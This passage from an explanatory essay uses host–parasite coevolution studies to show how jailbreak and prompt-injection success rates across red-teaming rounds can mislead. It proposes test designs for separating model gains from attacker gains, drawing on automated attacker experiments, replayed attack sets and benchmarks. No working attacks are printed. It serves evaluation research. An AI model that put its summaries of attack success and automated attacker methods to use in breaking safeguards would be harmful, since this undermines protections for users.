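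The flat line also did not show that each infection had become more harmful. Infected water fleas from more recent layers produced more parasite spores and lost more of their fertility. These measurements come only from hosts and parasites of the same period, so they cannot show whether changes in the host or the parasite were responsible. A fooling rate can similarly stay level while each successful attack becomes more serious.

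### Why one extra cell can mislead

Under the ability-minus-resistance formula, two rounds plus one extra cell are enough to separate changes in the hosts from changes in the parasites. The water fleas show how this can fail. We can treat the averages above as if they came from two dates, with 65% infection between contemporary hosts and parasites at both.

If the extra cell is past parasites on later hosts, infection falls from 65% to 55%. By the formula, the hosts gained 0.42 in resistance, and since infection between contemporaries stayed level, the parasites must have gained 0.42 in ability. If the extra cell is instead future parasites on earlier hosts, infection falls from 65% to 57%, and the formula implies that the parasites lost 0.34 in ability and the hosts lost as much resistance.

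The contradiction arises because the formula gives each parasite a single ability against every host, while the real parasites had specialised. A developer could make the same mistake by testing current attackers on last year's model. If they do poorly, they may have become worse attackers, or adapted to the current model and be out of practice with the old one.

If the formula holds, the log-odds in the two contemporary cells add up to the same total as those in the two mixed cells. With both cells filled, the contemporary total is 1.24 and the mixed total is 0.48, so no single value for "resistance gained" fits all four cells.

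### Escalation and cycling

In 2002, Buckling and Rainey published an experiment in which the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolved in the laboratory together with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. In such experiments, researchers regularly transfer part of a culture to fresh medium and can freeze samples for later tests. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) compares the results with those from the pond. Phages from two transfers earlier, or about 14 bacterial generations, infected the bacteria less well than phages from the same time as the bacteria did, and phages from two transfers later infected them better. Tests over gaps of tens of transfers also fitted a steady rise in the phages' ability to infect the bacteria.

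In the pond, by contrast, future parasites did worse than contemporary ones. Gandon and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of evolution. In an arms race, or escalation, both sides keep accumulating improvements, so later parasites do better against any given host. In cycling, parasites adapt to whichever hosts are common, those hosts then become rare, and the parasites' advantage disappears until similar hosts become common again.

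In an invented example of escalation, attackers' ability and models' resistance both rise by 1 each round. Under cycling, attackers and models instead repeat the same three strategies every three rounds.

| Attackers' round, relative to the model's | Fooling rate under escalation | Fooling rate under cycling |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds earlier | 5% | 54% |
| One round earlier | 14% | 14% |
| Same round | 30% | 30% |
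| One round later | 54% | 54% |
| Two rounds later | 76% | 14% |

The ordinary fooling rate is 30% in every round under both patterns, and tests one round apart cannot distinguish them either. Only tests two rounds apart can, which is why Gandon and colleagues recommend measuring over long periods.

The choice of gap also matters within a single cycle. In their simplest model, the common types of host and parasite rise and fall in regular waves, with the parasites slightly behind. If a full cycle takes time T, the parasites lag by L and the experimenter shifts the dates by D, contemporary parasites do better than both past and future ones only if

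2L < D < T − 2L

Suppose a cycle takes twelve months and the lag is two months. With a shift of two months, future parasites do best and past ones worst, which looks like escalation. With a shift of six months, contemporary parasites do best, as in the pond. With a shift of twelve months, all three rates are equal, which looks like no change.

Pooling samples over time reduces the measured swing. In the same model, pooling over half a cycle leaves about 41% of the swing, and pooling over a whole cycle leaves none. Each layer of mud may hold 10 to 20 generations of water fleas, so the differences between single generations could have been larger than those in the table. A round of attacks that lasts for months would blur changes in the same way.

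Escalation may not last either. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, a 2011 paper on the same bacterium and phage, attributes this shift to the increasing loss of fitness that comes with resisting or infecting every opponent. The review *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* adds that some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage and phages that infected every host. General resistance was therefore possible, but it probably reduced fitness too much to spread. A few rounds of progress are thus weak evidence that progress will continue.

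Cycling matters to developers because an old weakness can return unnoticed. Gandon and colleagues describe a patient with hepatitis C whose stored blood samples covered 14 years. Antibodies from the final year neutralised the previous year's strain of the virus but not the original strain.

### Current individuals against ancestral opponents

Researchers who simulate evolution can store every generation on a computer. In 1995, Cliff and Miller used this to look for progress in simulated contests between pursuers and evaders. They ran the best pursuer of each generation against the best evader of that generation and of every earlier one. They showed each result as a shaded square in a grid called a CIAO plot, short for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". If later individuals beat their opponents' ancestors by ever wider margins, the shading changes smoothly across the grid. If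 strategies recur in regular cycles, the grid shows diagonal stripes.

In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) tested this on rock–paper–scissors. They evolved two populations of 20 players for 256 generations, with each player's genes setting how often it chose each move. When one population favoured paper, scissors spread in the other, and then rock spread in the first. A full cycle took about 40 generations. The plots showed the expected stripes, which were clearer after image processing.

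Irregular cycling instead produced a patchwork like tartan, but random drift can produce the same pattern. Of 22 published plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found, ten looked like tartan, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and none had regular stripes. Even a well-filled table may therefore leave the cause of a pattern uncertain. This matters less to a developer who only wants to know whether a new model resists these particular attackers better than the old one, since the relevant cells show that directly.

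An individual that beats its opponents' ancestors may still lose to unfamiliar opponents. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes progress against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents. It estimates the last kind by testing individuals against opponents that evolved in separate runs. In early experiments with competing robots, agents improved at first, then got better against current opponents but worse against others. A model that resists every attacker it has trained against could have the same weakness, and only tests with attackers from outside the project would reveal it.

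### Automated attackers can be stored too

Developers can save an attacking model as easily as a defending one, so they can run the biologists' experiment on AI systems. *FORK* (2026) trained an attacker and a guardrail for AI agents in alternation, then tested all four versions of the attacker against all five versions of the guardrail. The attacker's success rate against the guardrail it had just trained on stayed nearly level, at 37.5%, 35.9% and 39.1% after its second, third and fourth updates.

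The full table suggests that the guardrail had mostly stopped improving. Averaged over all four attackers, success fell from 51.0% against the original guardrail to 36.5% and then 32.7% after its first two updates, and it never went lower. The attacker was barely improving either, as its three updates raised its success against the current guardrail by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points, or about one, three and one extra successes among 65 test cases. The success rate stayed level mostly because neither side was changing much, unlike in the pond, where both sides were changing.

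The GPT-Red experiments look more like escalation. Wallace and colleagues found that later versions of their attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. When they trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it was training on and got worse against others. This supports the earlier concern that attackers in fixed-model arms may learn tricks that work on only one model.

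*CoDeL* (2026), another project on protecting agents, froze one side at a time:

| What kept training | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only, against stored attacks | 40.4% | 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the attacker gained 1.65 in log-odds. Adding this to the fall of 2.5 in the top row gives the defender a gain of more than 4, but this sum is only a rough guess because an attacker with a frozen target may learn narrower tricks than one whose target keeps changing. In the middle row, the stored attacks' success rate had already dropped to 4.5% after three rounds, so further progress by the defender would barely show.

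Running different attackers against the same defender is safer. *CoER* (2026) did this with three stages of an attacker's training and an unmodified defender. Among attacks that reached the agent, success rose from 38.8% to 49.6% and then 65.7%, a total gain of 1.1 in log-odds that must have come from the attacker. However, the ranking of attackers varied from one defender to another, which again suggests some specialisation. Even so, the difference between two defenders can be so large that the choice of attacker hardly affects the comparison. Each of six attackers succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the finished CoER defender and at least 15% of the time against a version that had skipped one stage of training.

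### Where the comparison with people fails

Human attackers who have practiced for three months cannot go back to what they knew at the start, so there is no result for early attackers against the new model. Testing also changes people, who can carry ideas from one model to the next, whereas an infection in one dish does not affect the spores in another.

Stored attacks are a poor substitute for the missing novice attackers. Unlike a revived parasite, which is a whole organism, a stored attack is a single move that cannot adapt when a new model blocks it. Replaying stored attacks therefore tends to overstate the gain in resistance.

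The cell for late attackers and the old model is easier to fill, because a developer can keep the old model running. Specialisation should also distort this test less than it did in the pond, because a person who learns a new trick usually remembers the old ones, whereas a parasite population can lose its old types as it adapts to new hosts. If the same people do better against the old model than they did originally, under the same rules, they have probably learned. A fall in the whole pool's success is harder to interpret, because people who knew the old tricks may have left.

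For organisms that researchers cannot store, Gandon and colleagues suggest comparing places instead of dates. If populations do not evolve in sync, parasites from another pond can substitute for parasites from another time. With human attackers, researchers would similarly exchange teams that had practised on different models. But comparing places can miss changes that comparing dates detects. An earlier experiment with *Daphnia magna* and *Pasteuria ramosa* from distant populations found no sign that parasites did better against their local hosts, possibly because the populations were too far apart.

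## Designing a test that separates model change from attacker change

Human attackers cannot unlearn what they learned in earlier rounds, so a developer has to plan a fair comparison before the attacks begin. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A drug trial would fail this condition if it compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, however many patients took part. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures its underlying probability.

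One of their examples shows how validity can fail. A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether each attack succeeded. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It can still report 46% for one system and 60% for the other. On average, the reported rate is

(share of real successes recognised × true rate) + (share of failures mistaken for successes × (1 − true rate))

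Their figures imply that on the first system the judge recognises 76% of real successes and mistakes 16% of failures for successes, which gives a measured success rate of 38% + 8% = 46%. On the second it recognises 90% and mistakes 30%, which gives 45% + 15% = 60%. Retraining can change how a model words its answers, so the same error can arise between rounds. Checking a sample of verdicts by hand for each model would reveal it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which applies a set of known jailbreaks to many systems, leaves out one category of attack because of a similar kind of fault, a problem with its evaluator.

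*Red Teaming*, an earlier abstract from the same project, argues that success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". Successive rounds fail the coherence condition because the probability of a break depends partly on the attackers' skill, which changes between rounds. But a comparison that meets both conditions is sound, so a test can address the objection by giving both models the same kind of attacker, goals, budget and judge.

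Kaur (2026) adds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failed attack is evidence of safety only if the attackers are more likely to break an unsafe model than a safe one. If they would break either kind 90% of the time, a failed attack is no evidence of safety. If they would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine.

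### Six designs

| Design | What it holds constant | What it estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Time, tries, tools and pay | The model's gain minus the attackers' gain | Careful records |
| Same people on old and new models | The people | The gain against that team | Keeping the old model running |
| Fresh attackers, randomly assigned | Experience and, on average, skill | The gain against newcomers | Constant recruitment |
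| Held-out attackers | The absence of their work from training | Whether the gain extends to unfamiliar people | Attacks that the developer cannot train on |
| Replayed attacks | The attacks themselves | How many known attacks still work | Computing time |
| Pinned automated attacker, memory reset | Ability, tools and budget | The gain against that attacker | Computing time and occasional replacement |

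**Equal budgets** are necessary for every other design, though they do not prevent learning or turnover. They are harder to enforce than they seem. For Anthropic's bug bounty, Sharma and colleagues estimated working hours from usage logs and calibrated the estimates against a survey in which people may have overstated their time. A burst of queries in the logs could also have come from a script. Redwood had attackers clock in and out, which is more reliable.

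Account bans complicate the count too, because a banned attacker loses time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests telling testers when the system would have banned them, adding the time it would take to evade the ban, and letting them continue.

**Testing the same people on both models**, as in Redwood's crossover, removes turnover and constant differences in skill. It can still fail if people carry ideas or answers from one model to the next. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers in a continuing programme will eventually receive requests they have already fulfilled, so they know what a correct answer contains. Randomly assigning each person different requests on the two models avoids this repetition.

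Clymer and colleagues would also drop contractors who do much worse than their peers, to keep the others motivated. This raises the pool's average success rate without anybody improving, but the comparison between models remains valid as long as everyone finishes attacking both models before the developer dismisses anyone.

**Fresh attackers** have no earlier practice that could distort the result, and randomly assigning them to the two models balances their skill on average. Each person can serve as a fresh attacker only once. Newcomers may also know attacks that other people have published since the last round, so the newcomers for both models need to be recruited at the same time. The alternative is a fixed-model arm, as in the 20-round experiment, where practice builds up in two separate crowds and the evaluator subtracts one trend from the other.

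New attackers may be too weak to reveal a difference. Kaur calculates that when 520 test prompts produce no failures, the odds that the model fails once in 1,000 prompts rather than once in 2,000 fall by less than a quarter.

**Held-out attackers** can reveal whether a model has merely learned the habits of particular people, as the reserved writers did in Adversarial NLI. These attackers can still improve with practice, so this design works best combined with one that controls for learning. In OpenAI's GPT-Red project, Wallace and colleagues held out attacks instead of attackers. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on datasets and a whole type of task that they had kept out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each test, and up to 89%. But GPT-Red had also supplied the training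 attacks, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

### Why replayed attacks run out

Replaying stored attacks takes little effort and keeps the attacks the same for every model, but the result can be far from what a live attacker would achieve. Nasr and colleagues tested models on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an AI agent encounters planted instructions. The benchmark's standard attack never worked on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but an automated search for attacks succeeded against it in 75% of the scenarios. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that a similar standard attack scored 0% against most of the models it tested. An old and a new model could both score zero on such an attack and still differ greatly in resistance.

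Even good human-written attacks go out of date. GPT-5.6 resists every attack in the dataset from Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest, so that dataset can no longer show whether the model's successors are harder to break.

A known attack can also be less effective than asking directly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports unsafe answers to 20.3% of requests for sexual content without jailbreaks and 17.7% with them.

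The attacks in a collection depend largely on the defences the attackers faced. *CounterSteer* (2026) replays attacks that people had adapted to other models. Those that forged conversation turns or tool calls worked 10% to 30% of the time. Encoded and disguised attacks, the kind people write to evade a detector, make up most of the collection but worked only about 0.4% of the time. A different mix would have produced a very different overall rate against the same model. *CounterSteer* cautions that it measures replay, "not live adaptation against our defense".

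### An automated attacker that stays the same

An automated attacker, unlike a human team, can stay equally skilled from year to year, but the developer has to keep the rest of the test set-up constant as well as the attacker's version number. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one well-known automated attack on one Llama model under several reasonable set-ups, varying details such as the chat format, the numerical precision and the filter on allowed characters. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they removed the system prompt. A developer who updated the test software between rounds could mistake a difference of this size for a change in the model.

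An attacker's memory can also distort the comparison. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red carried lessons from each of ten tasks to the next. An attacker that does this across models is better prepared for the second one. Clearing its memory before each model prevents this, and Wallace and colleagues did start each of their three runs from an independent initial state.

A reset attacker still varies from run to run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 attacks by AI models on a target that never changed. Gemini Flash-Lite took full control in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different paths in 100 runs. With a 56% success rate, two runs against identical targets would have different outcomes about half the time, so each model needs many runs.

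**The attacker falls behind as models improve.** On the median line fitted by Panfilov and colleagues, an evenly matched attacker breaks 31% of requests, one that is a unit weaker in capability breaks 7%, and one that is two units weaker breaks 1.4%. In a test of 100 requests, 1.4% is about one break, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

Panfilov and colleagues make a similar forecast for a human attacker, whom they assume would score 89.8% on the MMLU-Pro test. On their line, this person would succeed with about 11% of harmful requests against a model that scored 95%. They also assume that the person stops learning, though they acknowledge that real attackers carry each new exploit from one kind of harmful request to another.

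A developer should replace the automated attacker before its success rate gets close to zero. Running the old and new attackers on the same models for one round shows how much stronger the replacement is, so the developer can join the two series of results.

**The attacker used for testing should not also supply training data.** Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against successive OpenAI models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. Its success rate fell with every model, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. Practice by the attacker cannot explain the fall. But OpenAI had trained each of these models on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors, so the models may have improved more against this family of attackers than against others. *Climbing the Hill* found that attackers trained on one model also worked on models they had not been trained against. To avoid the bias, a developer could therefore train an attacker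 on models outside the comparison and never use its attacks as training data.

**Results from automated attackers only partly match results from human ones.** *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences. Experienced people succeeded more often against one called CYGNET than against a related one called RR, although automated attacks had suggested that CYGNET was the tougher of the two. The evidence is imperfect because the automated results for CYGNET came from its developers' own paper.

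Automated attackers have since improved. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search did better than two of the three people who tried every shared scenario, and slightly worse than the third. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the average human success rate in OpenAI's prompt-injection test without first trying its attacks on the target. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated methods succeeded more often than people on most of a platform's challenges, though people sometimes did better on tasks that called for creative reasoning.

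These results show how often each kind of attacker succeeds, but not whether human and automated attackers agree on how much harder a new model is to attack than its predecessor. The best automated method can also differ between versions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the most effective attack on Claude Fable 5.1 made no refinements. Using several different automated attackers is therefore safer than using one, and they should supplement human attackers, not replace them.

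### Success within a number of tries

If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a set of requests, the success rate within k tries is the average of these chances. It rises more slowly than the formula predicts for a request of average difficulty, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains, because attacks succeed right away on easy requests but need many tries on hard ones. In the study of Fable 5, about half of the successes by one multi-step attack came at its first step (247 of 477), and the share was similar for Fable 5.1 (364 of 670).

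The choice of k can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose every request has a 10% chance of succeeding per try on model A, while on model B a fifth of the requests have a 60% chance and the rest have a 1% chance.

| Tries allowed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% |
| 50 | 99% | 52% |

Model B looks slightly easier to break with one try and much harder with ten. Publishing the whole curve of attack success against number of tries avoids having to choose between these results. Extending the curve beyond the largest number of tries tested is risky, because *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes earlier findings that success follows a simple power law as tries increase.

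Extra tries can also make an attacker look more skilled. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times without a jailbreak, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in a published comparison had scored 88% with about as many tries. The two results used different judges, so they are only roughly comparable.

**Pooling attackers has the same effect as adding tries.** If three people attack independently and each has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. Five people with a 26% chance each have the same pooled rate. A developer who moved from three attackers to five could therefore miss a fall in the individual success rate from 40% to 26%.

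The 78% figure assumes that each person's chance of success is independent of the others'. If everybody can break the same 40% of requests and nobody can break the rest, three people together still break only 40%. The pooled rate also depends on when another person is allowed to try. In the test by Li and colleagues, a second person tried a request only if the first had partly succeeded. If 40% of first attempts succeed fully and 20% partly, a second person with the same 40% chance raises the total only to 48%. The success rate per person is therefore the safer basis for comparing models, with the pooled rate reported separately as a measure of what a group can do.

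### Time to break, including people who never succeed

Li and colleagues gave each attacker up to 30 minutes and reported average times of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes for successful attacks on the four defences. Leaving out the failures makes such averages misleading, because a tougher model leaves only the quick successes to count. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues shows how far wrong this can go:

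| GPT-5 Mini | Scenarios broken | Median queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75% | 58 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 69% | 38 |

Judged by the median, the defended model looks easier to break, although the search broke it in fewer scenarios.

The remedy is to include the time people spend without succeeding, as Redwood did when it divided total working time by the number of breaks.

Suppose ten people each get up to an hour on each of two models, and stop at their first break. On the old model, eight succeed after 22 minutes on average and two fail. The total is 8 × 22 + 2 × 60 = 296 minutes, or 37 minutes per break. On the new model, three succeed after 28 minutes on average and seven fail, for a total of 504 minutes, or 168 per break. The average time among successful attempts rises by only about a quarter, but the total time per break is about four and a half times as long.

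This calculation works best if the chance of a break stays about the same from minute to minute. If most breaks come early, longer sessions raise the time per break even though the model is the same. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients still alive when a study ends, avoids that assumption. A Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of attacks that succeed by each point in time. It counts people who run out of time as still trying until their session ends.

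*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to automated attacks that try up to ten strategies per task. It adds up the share of tasks broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. If the first strategy breaks 40% of tasks and later ones break no more, the sum is 4. If no tasks are broken until the tenth strategy breaks 40%, the sum is 0.4. The final success rate is 40% in both cases, but the second model resisted the first nine strategies.

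Their method also compares two conditions by the chance that the next strategy succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. They use it to compare attacks in different languages within each harmful task, so that differences in task difficulty cancel. A developer could compare model versions instead, and do so within each person as well as each task.

People who give up early are harder to account for than people who run out of time. They often quit because they are stuck, but counting only their minutes up to that point assumes they would have done as well as anyone else had they continued. Paying people for the whole session, with a bonus for breaking the model, should reduce early quitting. If some still quit, success within the full session is the safer measure because it counts them as having failed.

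### How many breaks a test needs

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the time to break, at the usual 5% significance level. If breaks are independent and occur at a steady rate, the variance of the estimated log ratio is about 1/(breaks of the old model) + 1/(breaks of the new model). The test needs

1/old + 1/new = (ln 2)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 0.061

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With equal time on each model, the old one breaks twice as often, so the requirement comes to about 49 breaks of the old model and 25 of the new. At Redwood's times of 13 and 26 minutes, that is roughly 11 hours of work per model.

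A test with real attackers needs more hours because breaks by the same person are not independent. Suppose attackers' speeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural-log scale, so that someone one standard deviation above average works about 1.65 times as fast as average. With a separate group for each model, differences between people add 2 × 0.25 ÷ (people per group) to the variance. If the same people attack both models, their general speed cancels out, leaving only differences in how much harder each person finds the new model. The last row below assumes these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3.

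| Design | People | Hours per model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 10 per group | 58 |
| Separate groups | 20 per group | 18 |
| Separate groups | 40 per group | 13 |
| Same people on both models | 10 in total | 12 |

With eight people per group, differences between people alone push the variance above 0.061, so no number of extra hours would be enough. The standard deviations are assumed, but a pilot could measure them.

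### A protocol with returning and fresh attackers

The following test compares an old model with its successor:

1. Keep the old model running with the same filters and settings as in the last round.
2. Invite back ten attackers from the last round and recruit 40 fresh ones.
3. Have everyone attack both models in random order, with different requests on each. Returning attackers spend 90 minutes on each model and fresh attackers an hour.
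4. Hide which model is which. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different random set of model names, which also makes it harder for people to swap tips about a particular model.
5. Record the person, model, order, time and outcome of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot repair a flawed comparison afterwards without such detailed records.
6. Clear the automated attacker's memory and run it on each model many times. Replay the last round's attacks on both models as well.
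7. Train the next model only on attacks from a randomly chosen half of the people, so that the next round includes held-out attackers.

The human part takes 110 hours, or $5,500 at $50 an hour. Newcomers will probably be slower than Redwood's practised contractors, and may need longer sessions to produce enough breaks.

Randomizing the order allows two comparisons. In the first session, 20 fresh attackers attack the old model and another 20 attack the new one, with no ideas carried over from an earlier session. After the second session, everyone has attacked both, so a mixed-effects model can compare the two within each person.

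Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Minutes per break | Old model, last round | Old model, now | New model, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning attackers | 20 | 13 | 26 |
| Fresh attackers, first session | – | 22 | 33 |

Each comparison has a different meaning:

| Comparison | Change | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Returning attackers, old model last round and new model now | 20 to 26 | The model's gain minus the attackers' gain, as in an ordinary comparison of rounds |
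| Returning attackers, both models now | 13 to 26 | The new model is twice as hard for experienced people |
| Returning attackers, old model last round and now | 20 to 13 | They have improved, through practice or newly published attacks |
| Fresh attackers, both models now | 22 to 33 | The new model is 1.5 times as hard for newcomers |
| Fresh and returning attackers, old model now | 22 and 13 | The effect of experience, mixed with the effect of who chose to return |

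The ordinary comparison suggests a gain of 30%, but the experienced attackers find the new model twice as hard to break as the old one. The gain is larger against them than against the newcomers, perhaps because retraining blocked the experienced attackers' favourite tricks. Confirming that difference between the groups would take more than ten times as many breaks as detecting a doubling in difficulty, so a single round can only suggest that it exists.

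From the second round onwards, the developer can also compare returning attackers whose earlier attacks were used in training with those whose attacks were not. A larger gain against the first group would mean the model had partly learned those people's habits. If the new model does better against the replayed attacks but not against people or the automated attacker, it has probably learned to block known attacks without becoming harder to break in new ways.
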